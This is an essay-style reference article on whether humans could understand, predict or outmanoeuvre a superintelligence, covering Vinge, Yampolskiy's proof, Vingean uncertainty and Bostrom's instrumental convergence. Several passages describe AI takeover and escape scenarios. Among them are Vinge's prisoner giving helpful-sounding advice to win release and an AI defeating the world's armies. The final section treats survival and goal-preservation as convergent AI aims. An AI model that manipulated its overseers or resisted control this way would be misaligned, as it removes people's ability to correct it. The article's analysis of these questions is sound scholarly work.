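# Whether humans could understand, predict or outmanoeuvre a superintelligence

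## The three claims and where they come from

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including mathematics, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one yet. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that humans could not understand such a system, predict it or outmanoeuvre it (get their way when it opposes them). Together these three claims make up the strong thesis.

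The thesis matters in practice because each ability can partly substitute for the others. An engineer who does not understand a machine can still test it, and a government that cannot predict a rival can still prepare for several outcomes. People who could not understand, predict or outmanoeuvre a superintelligence would have to rely on what they had decided before switching it on.

### What counts as a superintelligence

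In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter, roughly as a human is smarter than a chimpanzee.

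One machine could combine all three. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Extra hardware can speed up a program's thinking. Engineers can also copy the program, memories included, and let thousands of copies share what each one learns. A system of human-level ability might therefore gain a good deal of speed and collective superintelligence before anyone discovered how to build a qualitatively better mind.

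Genewein and colleagues also set out a scale. It borrows from a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised: an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Three points on the scale have names:

- Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a concrete bar, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify, because it excels in one domain only.
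- Universal AI is the theoretical ceiling, an agent with the highest possible score. No computer can run it. Real systems can only approximate it.

Some definitions of superintelligence are stricter than others. *Advanced agent properties*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, requires a superintelligence to outperform all humans on every cognitive problem. Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet because people already play some simple games perfectly, as the article notes, so "virtually all" cognitive problems is safer wording.

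A high bar can also make part of the strong thesis seem true by definition, because it requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts at everything, including strategy. Humanity might still outmanoeuvre such a system. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, which stops them from building a superintelligence of their own to solve the problem, whereas real opponents would have later tools, including other AI systems. A system could also be better at a task and still lose a conflict in which its opponents start with control of the power stations and the armies. Genewein and colleagues themselves insist that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

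### From Good to the event horizon

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard (Good 1962). They would then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor, and "explosive development in science" would follow.

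Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

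Good did not hold the strong thesis, however. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He expected to partly understand the first such machine through his own theory of how groups of neurons work together. His doubts began with later generations, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

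The idea that humans could not imagine a superior mind took shape in science fiction. Vernor Vinge, later a mathematician at San Diego State University, wrote the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, during his last year of high school, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). It is about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind. Vinge then proposed a sequel about a human with superhuman intelligence, but the editor John W. Campbell turned it down, saying nobody could write such a story.

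The blog post that recounts this episode, Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), calls Campbell's reasoning silly. Writers described space travel decades before NASA existed, and the novel *Flowers for Algernon* follows a man who becomes a genius after an operation. But as the post says, he reaches the upper limit of existing human abilities without exceeding it. Readers also learn of his genius through its results, such as the languages he masters, and an author can report what a superior mind achieves without being able to supply its thoughts.

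Vinge turned the difficulty into a claim about the real future. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled saying at a 1982 AI conference that events after the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He illustrated the point by saying that Mark Twain, if brought to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two of explanation, but no explanation would ever get through to a goldfish. He compared the event to a black hole, from which outsiders can extract only a few kinds of information, and called it a singularity. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own writings, gives a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print.

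The fullest statement is in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge quoted Good's argument and complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...", and said science-fiction writers had encountered it early, as "an opaque wall across the future".

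The paper separates two kinds of superior mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute on the captors' clock, and after a few such years the prisoner could surely devise helpful-sounding advice that led to release. "Strong superhumanity" is better in kind, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say what it would be like. He imagines a dog's mind speeded up enormously, and doubts that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight.

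These two thought experiments support different parts of the strong thesis. The prisoner outmanoeuvres the captors with an ordinary human plan, which they could understand if someone explained it afterwards. Only strong superhumanity gives a reason to expect ideas that people could never understand. Vinge noted that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, but he thought the strong model was a better guide to the future.

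Others later named the most sweeping reading of Vinge the event horizon thesis. An entry on the forum LessWrong defines it as the claim that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies are not. Vinge did sometimes talk like this. He told the journalist Kevin Kelly that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point" (Kelly 1995, *Singular Visionary*). But in the 1993 paper he made forecasts about what lies beyond that point, for instance that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows. In the Lightspeed interview he also limited the claim to "the likes of you and me". Humans who had amplified their own intelligence along the way would be able to understand the new world.

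### Why the claims stand or fall separately

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the firmest defenders of the strong thesis, warns in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that unpredictability is not the same as incomprehensibility. Everyday cases show how much the claims differ.

Failure to understand someone does not entail failure to predict them or defeat by them. A small child does not understand what a parent does at the office, but can predict that the parent will leave at eight and come home at six. A shopkeeper who cannot follow a swindler's talk can beat him by never giving credit. Failure to predict does not entail either of the other failures. A parent who cannot predict which drawer a toddler will open next still understands the toddler well enough, and can keep the knives out of reach with a latch on each drawer. Finally, a person can understand and predict an opponent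 and still be defeated. A chess player with a bare king against a king and queen may understand the winning method, see every move coming and still lose.

Each claim affects how likely the others are, since someone who understands a plan will usually find it easier to foresee and block. But an argument for one claim does not automatically support the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Understanding a system can mean understanding its workings, which is knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, or understanding its ideas, which is following the proofs, designs or plans it comes up with. A teacher can follow a pupil's proof without knowing anything about the pupil's neurons. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow, which a mathematician can study line by line without tracing the computation that found it. Conversely, the engineers who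 built the chess computer Deep Blue knew its design thoroughly but, as Yampolskiy points out, did not know which move it would choose at each turn. Good's doubts concerned the workings of later machines, whereas Vinge's goldfish illustrates a failure to grasp ideas.

Prediction often depends on knowing what an agent wants. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. If a woman wants to see her sick brother, seeing him is her final goal and buying a train ticket is an instrumental one. An observer who knows her final goal may expect her to reach her brother without knowing whether she will go by train or by car.

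### How strong a claim?

Each claim also has stronger and weaker versions, and much of the apparent disagreement arises because people defend one version while their critics attack another.

Each claim can mean that the task is hard or that it is impossible, and more time, money or talent can overcome only a difficulty. It also matters who is trying. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer does, in the sense that for each part it employs someone who can explain it. A claim about one unaided person may well fail for an institution with computers, records and weaker AI systems. The field of action matters too. Arbital contrasts noughts and crosses, which people can explore completely, with "rich domains", which are too large and too little known for people to search the best strategies or rule out surprises. Its standard example of a rich domain is human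 psychology. The contrast is less clear in practice, because a real opponent at noughts and crosses is a person, whom a clever player might bribe or distract.

| Claim | A mild form | The strongest form |
|---|---|---|
| Humans could not understand it | One unaided person would struggle to follow its work in some fields | No institution, with any tools, could follow its ideas in any field |
| Humans could not predict it | One unaided person would often guess its next step wrongly | No institution could foresee anything about its actions or their results |
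| Humans could not outmanoeuvre it | One unaided person would usually lose to it in a rich domain | No institution could ever get its way against it, from any starting position |

Almost everyone in the debate accepts the mild forms, and few people defend every entry in the right-hand column.

### Who holds what

Yampolskiy comes close to the strongest forms of these claims. He holds that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even with full knowledge of its final goals, though he allows that statistical forecasts may do better than chance. He concedes less about control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, reports that he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

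Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. According to Arbital, a website much of which Yudkowsky wrote, a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The site also describes strong uncontainability, which is an agent's ability to win by means that people would not recognise as effective even if told of them in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept Vinge's Principle, that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do because doing so would require being as smart, but they think people can still foresee how the conflict would end.

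Bostrom also disagrees with Vinge about prediction. In a comment on Vinge's essay that Yampolskiy reproduces, he expects some features of a world with superintelligence to be foreseeable, partly because its makers could influence its values. But he takes seriously the danger that it would defeat human attempts to control it. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who finds it "ridiculous" to deny that useful predictions are possible and proposes to start by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

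Another physicist, David Deutsch, rejects the claim about understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and external memory.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the claim about being outmanoeuvred. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they doubt that AI will be much better than trained people with good tools at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, and they expect institutions to keep control by fairly ordinary means. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is also optimistic. According to Koçak and colleagues, he expects countermeasures to keep pace with attacks, with each person's AI assistant screening out manipulation much as a spam filter screens out junk mail. Koçak and colleagues compared his reasoning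 with Yampolskiy's and found that both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but differ over how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

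## Predicting the outcome without predicting the actions

A beginner playing chess against a world champion can't predict the champion's moves but has little doubt that the champion will win. The best-known argument that people could not predict a superintelligence is about its actions, and leaves open how well they could predict the results.

### Vinge's Principle

Vinge's Principle says that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. None of its programmers could play that well, so none of them could have predicted its move in every position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a program with superhuman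 skill at chess gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". The article limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the principle into a proof by contradiction in 2019, and his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats it unchanged. It has five steps:

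1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 1 to 3 imply that some person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts step 4. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

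The argument is valid, because if steps 2, 3 and 4 are true, step 1 must be false. But whether steps 2 and 3 are true depends on how the person arrives at the prediction, how long it takes and how much it covers.

When chess players used to adjourn a long game overnight, one of them sealed the next move in an envelope. An arbiter who looked inside could predict that move perfectly without being any better at chess. Step 3 fails here because the arbiter got the move from the player who had worked it out. It would fail for the same reason if a superintelligence honestly announced its plans.

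Someone could predict a program's actions without understanding them by running a copy of it. Deep Blue's engineers could have run a second machine slightly ahead of the first. Barring random variation, it would have chosen the same moves, and an engineer could have read them off the screen. This is harmless with a chess computer, but *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) argues that simulating an optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal, amounts to creating one. People who ran a copy of a superintelligence to find out whether the original was safe would already have switched on a superintelligence. They would also need to give the copy everything the original was going to see and hear, including other people's reactions to it, and they could not know all of that beforehand.

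A reader's comment below Arbital's article asks whether we could work through Deep Blue's computations with pen and paper. Given enough time, a person without a copy could do so in principle. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* puts the machine's speed at over 100 million moves a second. A person who examined one move a second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its work, and about 570 years to reproduce three minutes, a typical allowance for one tournament move.

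The commenter wonders whether Deep Blue is then better at chess than people or only faster, and either answer is a problem for the proof. If being smart has nothing to do with speed, a patient enough clerk is as smart as any program, and no program could meet the definition in step 4. If speed counts, the clerk can make the same decisions without being as smart, so step 3 is false. The proof therefore applies only to predictions that arrive in time to be useful.

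Predicting some of an agent's decisions is far easier than predicting them all. A beginner knows that Kasparov will play his only legal move when he has just one, and that he will not overlook an obvious threat of checkmate. Copying those few decisions would not make the beginner a champion, so predicting them does not lead to the contradiction used in Yampolskiy's proof. His wording allows for this, since he denies only that people can predict "precisely and consistently". The exception matters because people who fear a superintelligence may mainly want to know whether it will ever copy itself to a computer outside their control, and the proof does not show that they could never find out. But predicting most decisions correctly may be of little use, since someone might foresee 39 of a champion's 40 moves and lose because of the other one.

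The proof also does not cover statistical forecasts, as Yampolskiy accepts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. Calibration alone is easy. Arbital points out that if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, giving each one 5 percent guarantees good calibration. A useful forecast must also discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the moves the machine goes on to make. Any club player can do this to some extent by favouring sensible moves over silly ones. Step 2 does not apply to such forecasts, because a player who gives four moves 25 percent each still does not know which one to play.

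The proof supports only a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. If a system performs better than a person in some domain, and the person would be physically able to carry out its decisions, then the person cannot correctly predict every one of those decisions by unaided thought in the time available. The condition about physical ability is necessary because performing well sometimes takes more than good decisions. For example, someone could know every cut a surgical robot will make but lack the steadiness to make those cuts.

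This result guarantees at least one wrong prediction. It does not establish how many there will be or how serious they are, and it does not cover outcomes.

### Kasparov, Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky begins by asking what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster in an imagined match against him. The puzzle is that Yudkowsky, by his own account, is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he can only guess at the best move, so he would make the same prediction for both men.

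Yudkowsky answers that the belief is a prediction that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won. There are an enormous number of such positions, but the prediction is still a real one, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would show it to be false. The more strongly Yudkowsky believes in Kasparov's superiority, the more probability he puts on those positions.

He then describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he can predict, even before getting in, that it will reach the airport. An astronomer predicts a planet's position by calculating forward from where it is now. The passenger does not even need to know where the journey starts, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

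Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being more confident of the result they lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They cannot predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI systems acting in the wider world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict exactly what they will do and easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

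Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. In a game against Deep Blue, you assign a probability to each of its legal moves every turn. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents in every position. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you should expect to beat RandomBlue, because its moves reflect no knowledge of chess beyond your own and are often ones you consider second-rate.

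A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which opponent plays it. Suppose your opponent gives away a rook, a move to which you had assigned a probability of 2 percent. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the move was drawn by lottery, so it is probably a blunder and you can expect to win sooner. If the opponent is Deep Blue, you have reason to look for a trap. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates has the best chance of winning, so its choice is evidence that giving up the rook is better than every alternative, including the move you thought best. Your position is probably worse than you had believed.

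That inference holds only if Deep Blue's search chose the move. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers said that a glitch in the first game of the 1997 match kept it from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random move instead. Kasparov took this for deep strategy. He won the game, but the move reportedly shook him so much that he played too cautiously for the rest of the match. If the story is true, RandomBlue in effect replaced Deep Blue for one move, and Kasparov reacted as though Deep Blue had chosen it.

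### A maze with ten forks

Two identical sets of forecasts can lead to opposite conclusions, as a simple maze shows. Every route through the maze passes ten forks with two branches each, and nobody can turn back. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, of which exactly one leads out. You have no map. Two people enter, one who tosses a coin at every fork and one who knows the maze and wants to get out.

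At each fork, you give left and right a probability of 1/2 each for both walkers. The walker with the coin needs ten correct tosses in a row, so the chance of getting out is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The walker who knows the maze gets out with probability 1.

Your forecasts for the two walkers would be the same even if you predicted whole routes instead of single turns. Without a map, you give each complete route a probability of 1/1,024 for either walker. The difference lies in how the walker's route is related to the maze. Let T be the route that the walker takes and R the route that leads out. The walker escapes if T = R. The coin-tosser's T is independent of R, so the two match one time in 1,024. For the walker who knows the maze, T equals R wherever the exit is. Your probabilities for T and for R, taken separately, are the same in both cases. Only the joint probabilities differ, meaning the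 probabilities of each route together with each location of the exit, and you can't get these from predictions about actions alone, however many you make.

Here too, you react to a surprise in opposite ways depending on the walker. Suppose a rumour makes you 90 percent sure that left is correct at the first fork. You now give a 90 percent chance that the walker who knows the maze will turn left. If the other walker follows a weighted coin that comes up left 90 percent of the time, your two forecasts are again identical. Before the toss, the chance that the coin will pick the correct branch is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. If it comes up right, the chance that its walker has gone the correct way falls to 10 percent. If the walker who knows the maze turns right, you conclude that the rumour was false and remain certain that this walker will get out.

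In chess you can see the whole board and you know all the rules, whereas in the maze you lack a fact about the world that a map would supply. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine everything about a vast structure of possible games, but neither you nor Stockfish can work out all the consequences. A stronger player knows more truths about that structure than you do, and a surprising move from that player reveals one of them.

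The chess case is hard to handle in standard probability theory, which assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows everything that follows from what they know. A logically omniscient observer who had assigned a probability to each of Deep Blue's moves in every possible position could work through every possible game to calculate the chance of each result, and would have to get the same answer for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue. Nobody can do that calculation in practice, so people can hold beliefs about the moves that are not quite consistent with their beliefs about the result. They can be right to do so, because Deep Blue's record is better evidence of who will win than a weak player's guesses about its next move.

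### Do people secretly predict the steps?

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed by the airport example. One argued that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that we do predict the path, only too quickly to notice. The ball will roll down from almost any point, and then roll down again from the next. If someone blocked the hole, we would change our prediction. So perhaps forecasts about drivers and chess champions also rest on tacit reasoning about the steps.

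This seems correct for pinball, where applying one rule about single steps repeatedly gives the result without reference to a goal. That is not enough for a game against Kasparov, because the RandomBlue example shows that someone can have the same expectations about each move whether or not the opponent is trying to win, and still need to know which is the case to predict the result. An agent with a goal also does not always move towards it. A driver may first head away from the airport to reach the motorway, whereas water, as another commenter observed, does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

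The objection is still partly right. The passenger has to believe that the car works and that some route to the airport is open. These are very general beliefs about steps. The passenger assumes that in any situation likely to come up, some available step will help and the driver will find it, but doesn't need to know which step. If no such step exists, the forecast will be wrong, however clever the driver is. So predicting an outcome takes some knowledge of the situation the agent is acting in, as well as of the agent.

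Another commenter found this unremarkable because thermostats behave the same way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for weeks ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the thermostat varies its actions. So a system can have predictable outcomes and unpredictable actions without superior intelligence. But the thermostat's actions are unpredictable only because an observer cannot see everything it responds to, whereas a weak chess player can see the whole board and still cannot predict Deep Blue's moves.

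Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more radical version of the objection in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They argue that the result of deliberation can be reached only by weighing reasons, so no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If people had a fairly simple procedure that could predict with certainty whether a system's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. Since their argument rules this out, they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

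They concede that this doesn't rule out high-probability forecasts, since people often predict their own decisions fairly well. One of them can be confident, without thinking about it, of not having ice cream for dinner. But they argue that when human survival is at stake, a forecast should come with a provable margin of error, and that nobody knows how to supply one for a generally intelligent system. That demand is reasonable, but the argument against certainty is weaker than it looks, because someone can know something about a decision without knowing the decision itself. Before a chess program begins its search, its designers may be able to prove that it will choose a legal move. The program could check that proof itself and would still have to search to select a move. Whether designers can prove anything as useful as safety is a separate question that belongs partly to computability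 theory.

### Agents that fade when one looks closely

The alignment researcher Abram Demski uses the term "Vingean agency" for the agency an observer sees in someone or something that seems to know everything the observer knows, and more. Suppose Bob sees Alice this way. He has no better guide to her beliefs than his own, so he understands her almost entirely through her goals. If he knows she wants cheese and she turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

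Agency of this sort depends on the observer. If Bob could calculate each of Alice's steps, he could predict her without referring to her goals. Ants may look like a simple mechanism to someone who has worked out how they get to the sugar, and like creatures that somehow find it to everyone else. Talk of goals makes up for missing knowledge, as most useful simplifications do, and it can still give correct predictions. An engineer can work out from a kettle's wattage when the water will boil, and that answer would still be right if someone else tracked every molecule.

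Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) develops this into a formal test, which he calls endorsement. Let P₁ and P₂ be the beliefs of two people. P₁ endorses P₂ on a question X if

P₁(X | P₂(X) = p) = p.

In words, if the first person learned that the second gives X a probability of p, the first would adopt p as well. Suppose two people both think a tossed coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and then one of them peeks. The other should now accept whatever the one who peeked believes. Demski extends the idea from beliefs to choices. Alice sees Bob as an agent with a certain goal when she would copy his choice, once she knew it, if she were pursuing that goal herself.

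This test easily distinguishes the two walkers in the maze. Anyone lost who wanted to get out would follow the walker who knows the maze and ignore the one with the coin. Likewise, a player who wanted to win would copy Deep Blue's move in a given position but not RandomBlue's. The test depends only on how the observer would respond after seeing a move, so the observer does not need to predict it.

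Demski prefers this to an earlier measure of Yudkowsky's, which compares what an agent achieves with what would happen if it acted at random. For the airport journey, that means imagining a driver who turns at random at each junction. Demski objects that the passenger does not actually expect this. To make the comparison, the passenger must forget that the driver is competent while keeping every other belief fixed, and it is not clear in general how to do that.

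An agent that designs a more capable successor, or rewrites its own program, must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for an agent's trust that its future self will apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, even though the agent can't predict exactly how. In Arbital's account, the designer can refer to the successor's actions only in general terms. It can try to prove that all of them will serve the goal, but it cannot check them one by one.

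Even justifying an agent's trust in its future self has proved difficult. If the agent trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning concludes, that reasoning becomes inconsistent, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. If it trusts its future self without any such reason, it can put off a task for ever, always expecting to do it later. *Embedded Agency* describes results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best.

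### When the forecast of the outcome fails

In some domains, greater intelligence gives no advantage. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. It would therefore be wrong to predict that a superintelligence would beat that person because it is smarter. Vinge's Principle does not apply here either, because both players already know the best moves.

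In a richer game, predicting the winner depends on knowing which player is better and by how much. Deep Blue had the same goal in both of its matches against Kasparov, but it lost the first 4–2 in 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in 1997. An observer who knew only its goal could not have predicted either result. Even in 1997 it won only two games, lost one and drew three, which is poor support for a confident forecast of any single game. Such forecasts become safe when the gap in skill is as wide as it now is between Stockfish and a human. When two programs are equally strong, knowing that both are trying to win doesn't help an observer predict which one will.

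A large advantage in general intelligence also does not ensure an advantage in every task. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) discusses an example from the software developer Maciej Cegłowski. Stephen Hawking was much smarter than a cat but not especially good at predicting one, and his physical limitations gave him little control over it.

The cat also shows that an agent can be hard to predict without being smarter than the observer. An AI system might find unexpected strategies by searching a part of a rich domain that people find hard to handle, while being less competent than people overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI programs fit this description. Poker beginners similarly baffle experts by betting on hands that no expert would play, and then lose money.

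Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predicted agent and the predictor. RandomBlue is a counterexample, at least if surprise means unexpected moves. It has no intelligence, but it is built to make improbable moves exactly as often as you expect Deep Blue to make them. You therefore have to look at a baffling opponent's results to tell whether it is brilliant or just odd.

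A correct forecast of the result can also leave out much that matters. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority of them are unsafe. A passenger may correctly predict that a friend will get them to the airport without foreseeing that the friend will run three red lights. This problem is easy to miss in chess, because a player who wins has no reason to care which pieces were lost. Outside chess, people care a great deal about things that an agent's goal may not include.

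The most serious failure comes from mistaking the goal. A parent playing chess with a small child may be trying to lose, and a spectator who doesn't realise this will predict the wrong winner. Greater ability makes such an error worse. Suppose the walker who knows the maze has come for a treasure at the end of a different route. This walker's chance of getting out is then 0 instead of 1, which is even lower than the chance of the walker with the coin.

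Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could ever learn an AI system's goals first and then use them to predict what it will do. They consider three accounts of a utility function, the ranking of outcomes that represents a system's goals. On the first, it merely summarises what the system tends to do, so using it to predict the system's behaviour is circular. On the second, the system acquires it in training, so developers cannot be sure what the system has acquired. A robot that learned to find a red square in a labyrinth might turn out to like the colour red and, given red paint, cover the floor with it. On the third, engineers write the goal into the system. They agree that this would solve the problem, but they see no sign that advanced AI will work that way.

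The charge of circularity goes too far. A summary of Kasparov's past victories is a good reason to expect another one, as long as he faces a similar opponent under similar conditions. The point about training is more damaging. Deep Blue's engineers wrote in its goal, so the favourite example of Vingean uncertainty comes from the easiest case. When a system gets its goals from training, a forecast of what it will achieve can be no more reliable than the evidence about those goals.

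## Predicting what a superintelligence would want

People need to know a very capable agent's goals to forecast what it will achieve, but they cannot question a machine that does not exist yet. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed three ways to work out those goals in advance. People could infer them from what the agent's designers intended, from any motives it inherited from a human mind, or from what almost any agent would need regardless of its final goal. Researchers have since begun to try a fourth way, looking for goals inside a trained network.

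### What the designers intended

If engineers can build a system that stably pursues the goal they chose, a forecaster who knows that goal can predict what the system will pursue. Bostrom points out that the forecaster can do this before the system exists, because they need to know only who will build it and what the builders will want from it. For example, anyone who had heard of IBM's plans for a chess computer could have predicted that it would try to win chess games.

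This is much less reliable when a system gets its goals from training, although the intended goal may still be the best guess. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks it fair to suppose that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other particular desire. But the best guess can easily be wrong. Suppose the intended goal has a probability of 20 percent and 8,000 other goals have a probability of 0.01 percent each. The intended goal is then 2,000 times as likely as any one of the others, but there is an 80 percent chance that the system has one of them instead.

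### What it inherited from a human mind

Bostrom's second route applies to whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the result as software. The emulation might keep the motives of the person scanned, perhaps even after engineers had made it far more intelligent. But Bostrom warns that the scanning or later enhancements could easily corrupt those motives.

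Even a perfect copy of a person would become harder to predict over time. The person's friends have only seen how he behaves with a job, neighbours and a normal lifespan, not with a thousand copies of himself and no equals.

This route does not clearly extend to language models, even though they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A brain emulation would copy the mechanism that gives a person motives, whereas a language model learns to continue texts, which describe bad people as well as good ones. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's warning against assuming that other minds share human motives. Yudkowsky's example is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently not asked whether a giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would find women attractive.

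### What almost any goal would require

The third route does not require any knowledge of the final goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, he notes, although doing so helps them with most of their other plans by keeping them out of trouble. He calls the idea instrumental convergence, and the argument for it has five steps:

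1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving almost any final goal, in a wide range of situations.
3. An intelligent agent will probably notice this.
4. An agent that notices it will usually pursue those means.
5. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those means, and we can predict this while knowing almost nothing about their final goals.

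Bostrom calls step 1 the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any purpose, including counting grains of sand. Some philosophers hold that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that an agent could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, so we can't use it to predict which are likely, but it does imply that a superintelligence would not have to be kind just because it is intelligent.

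For step 2, Bostrom lists five means, and he allows exceptions to all of them.

| Means | Why it usually helps | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An agent with many copies need not protect any one of them |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with different goals would work for those instead | It may adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it |
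| Better thinking | It will make better decisions | It may have reliable expert advice already |
| Better technology | It can produce more from the same materials | Developing the technology may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for most projects | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

The sea squirt is another exception to the third. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much.

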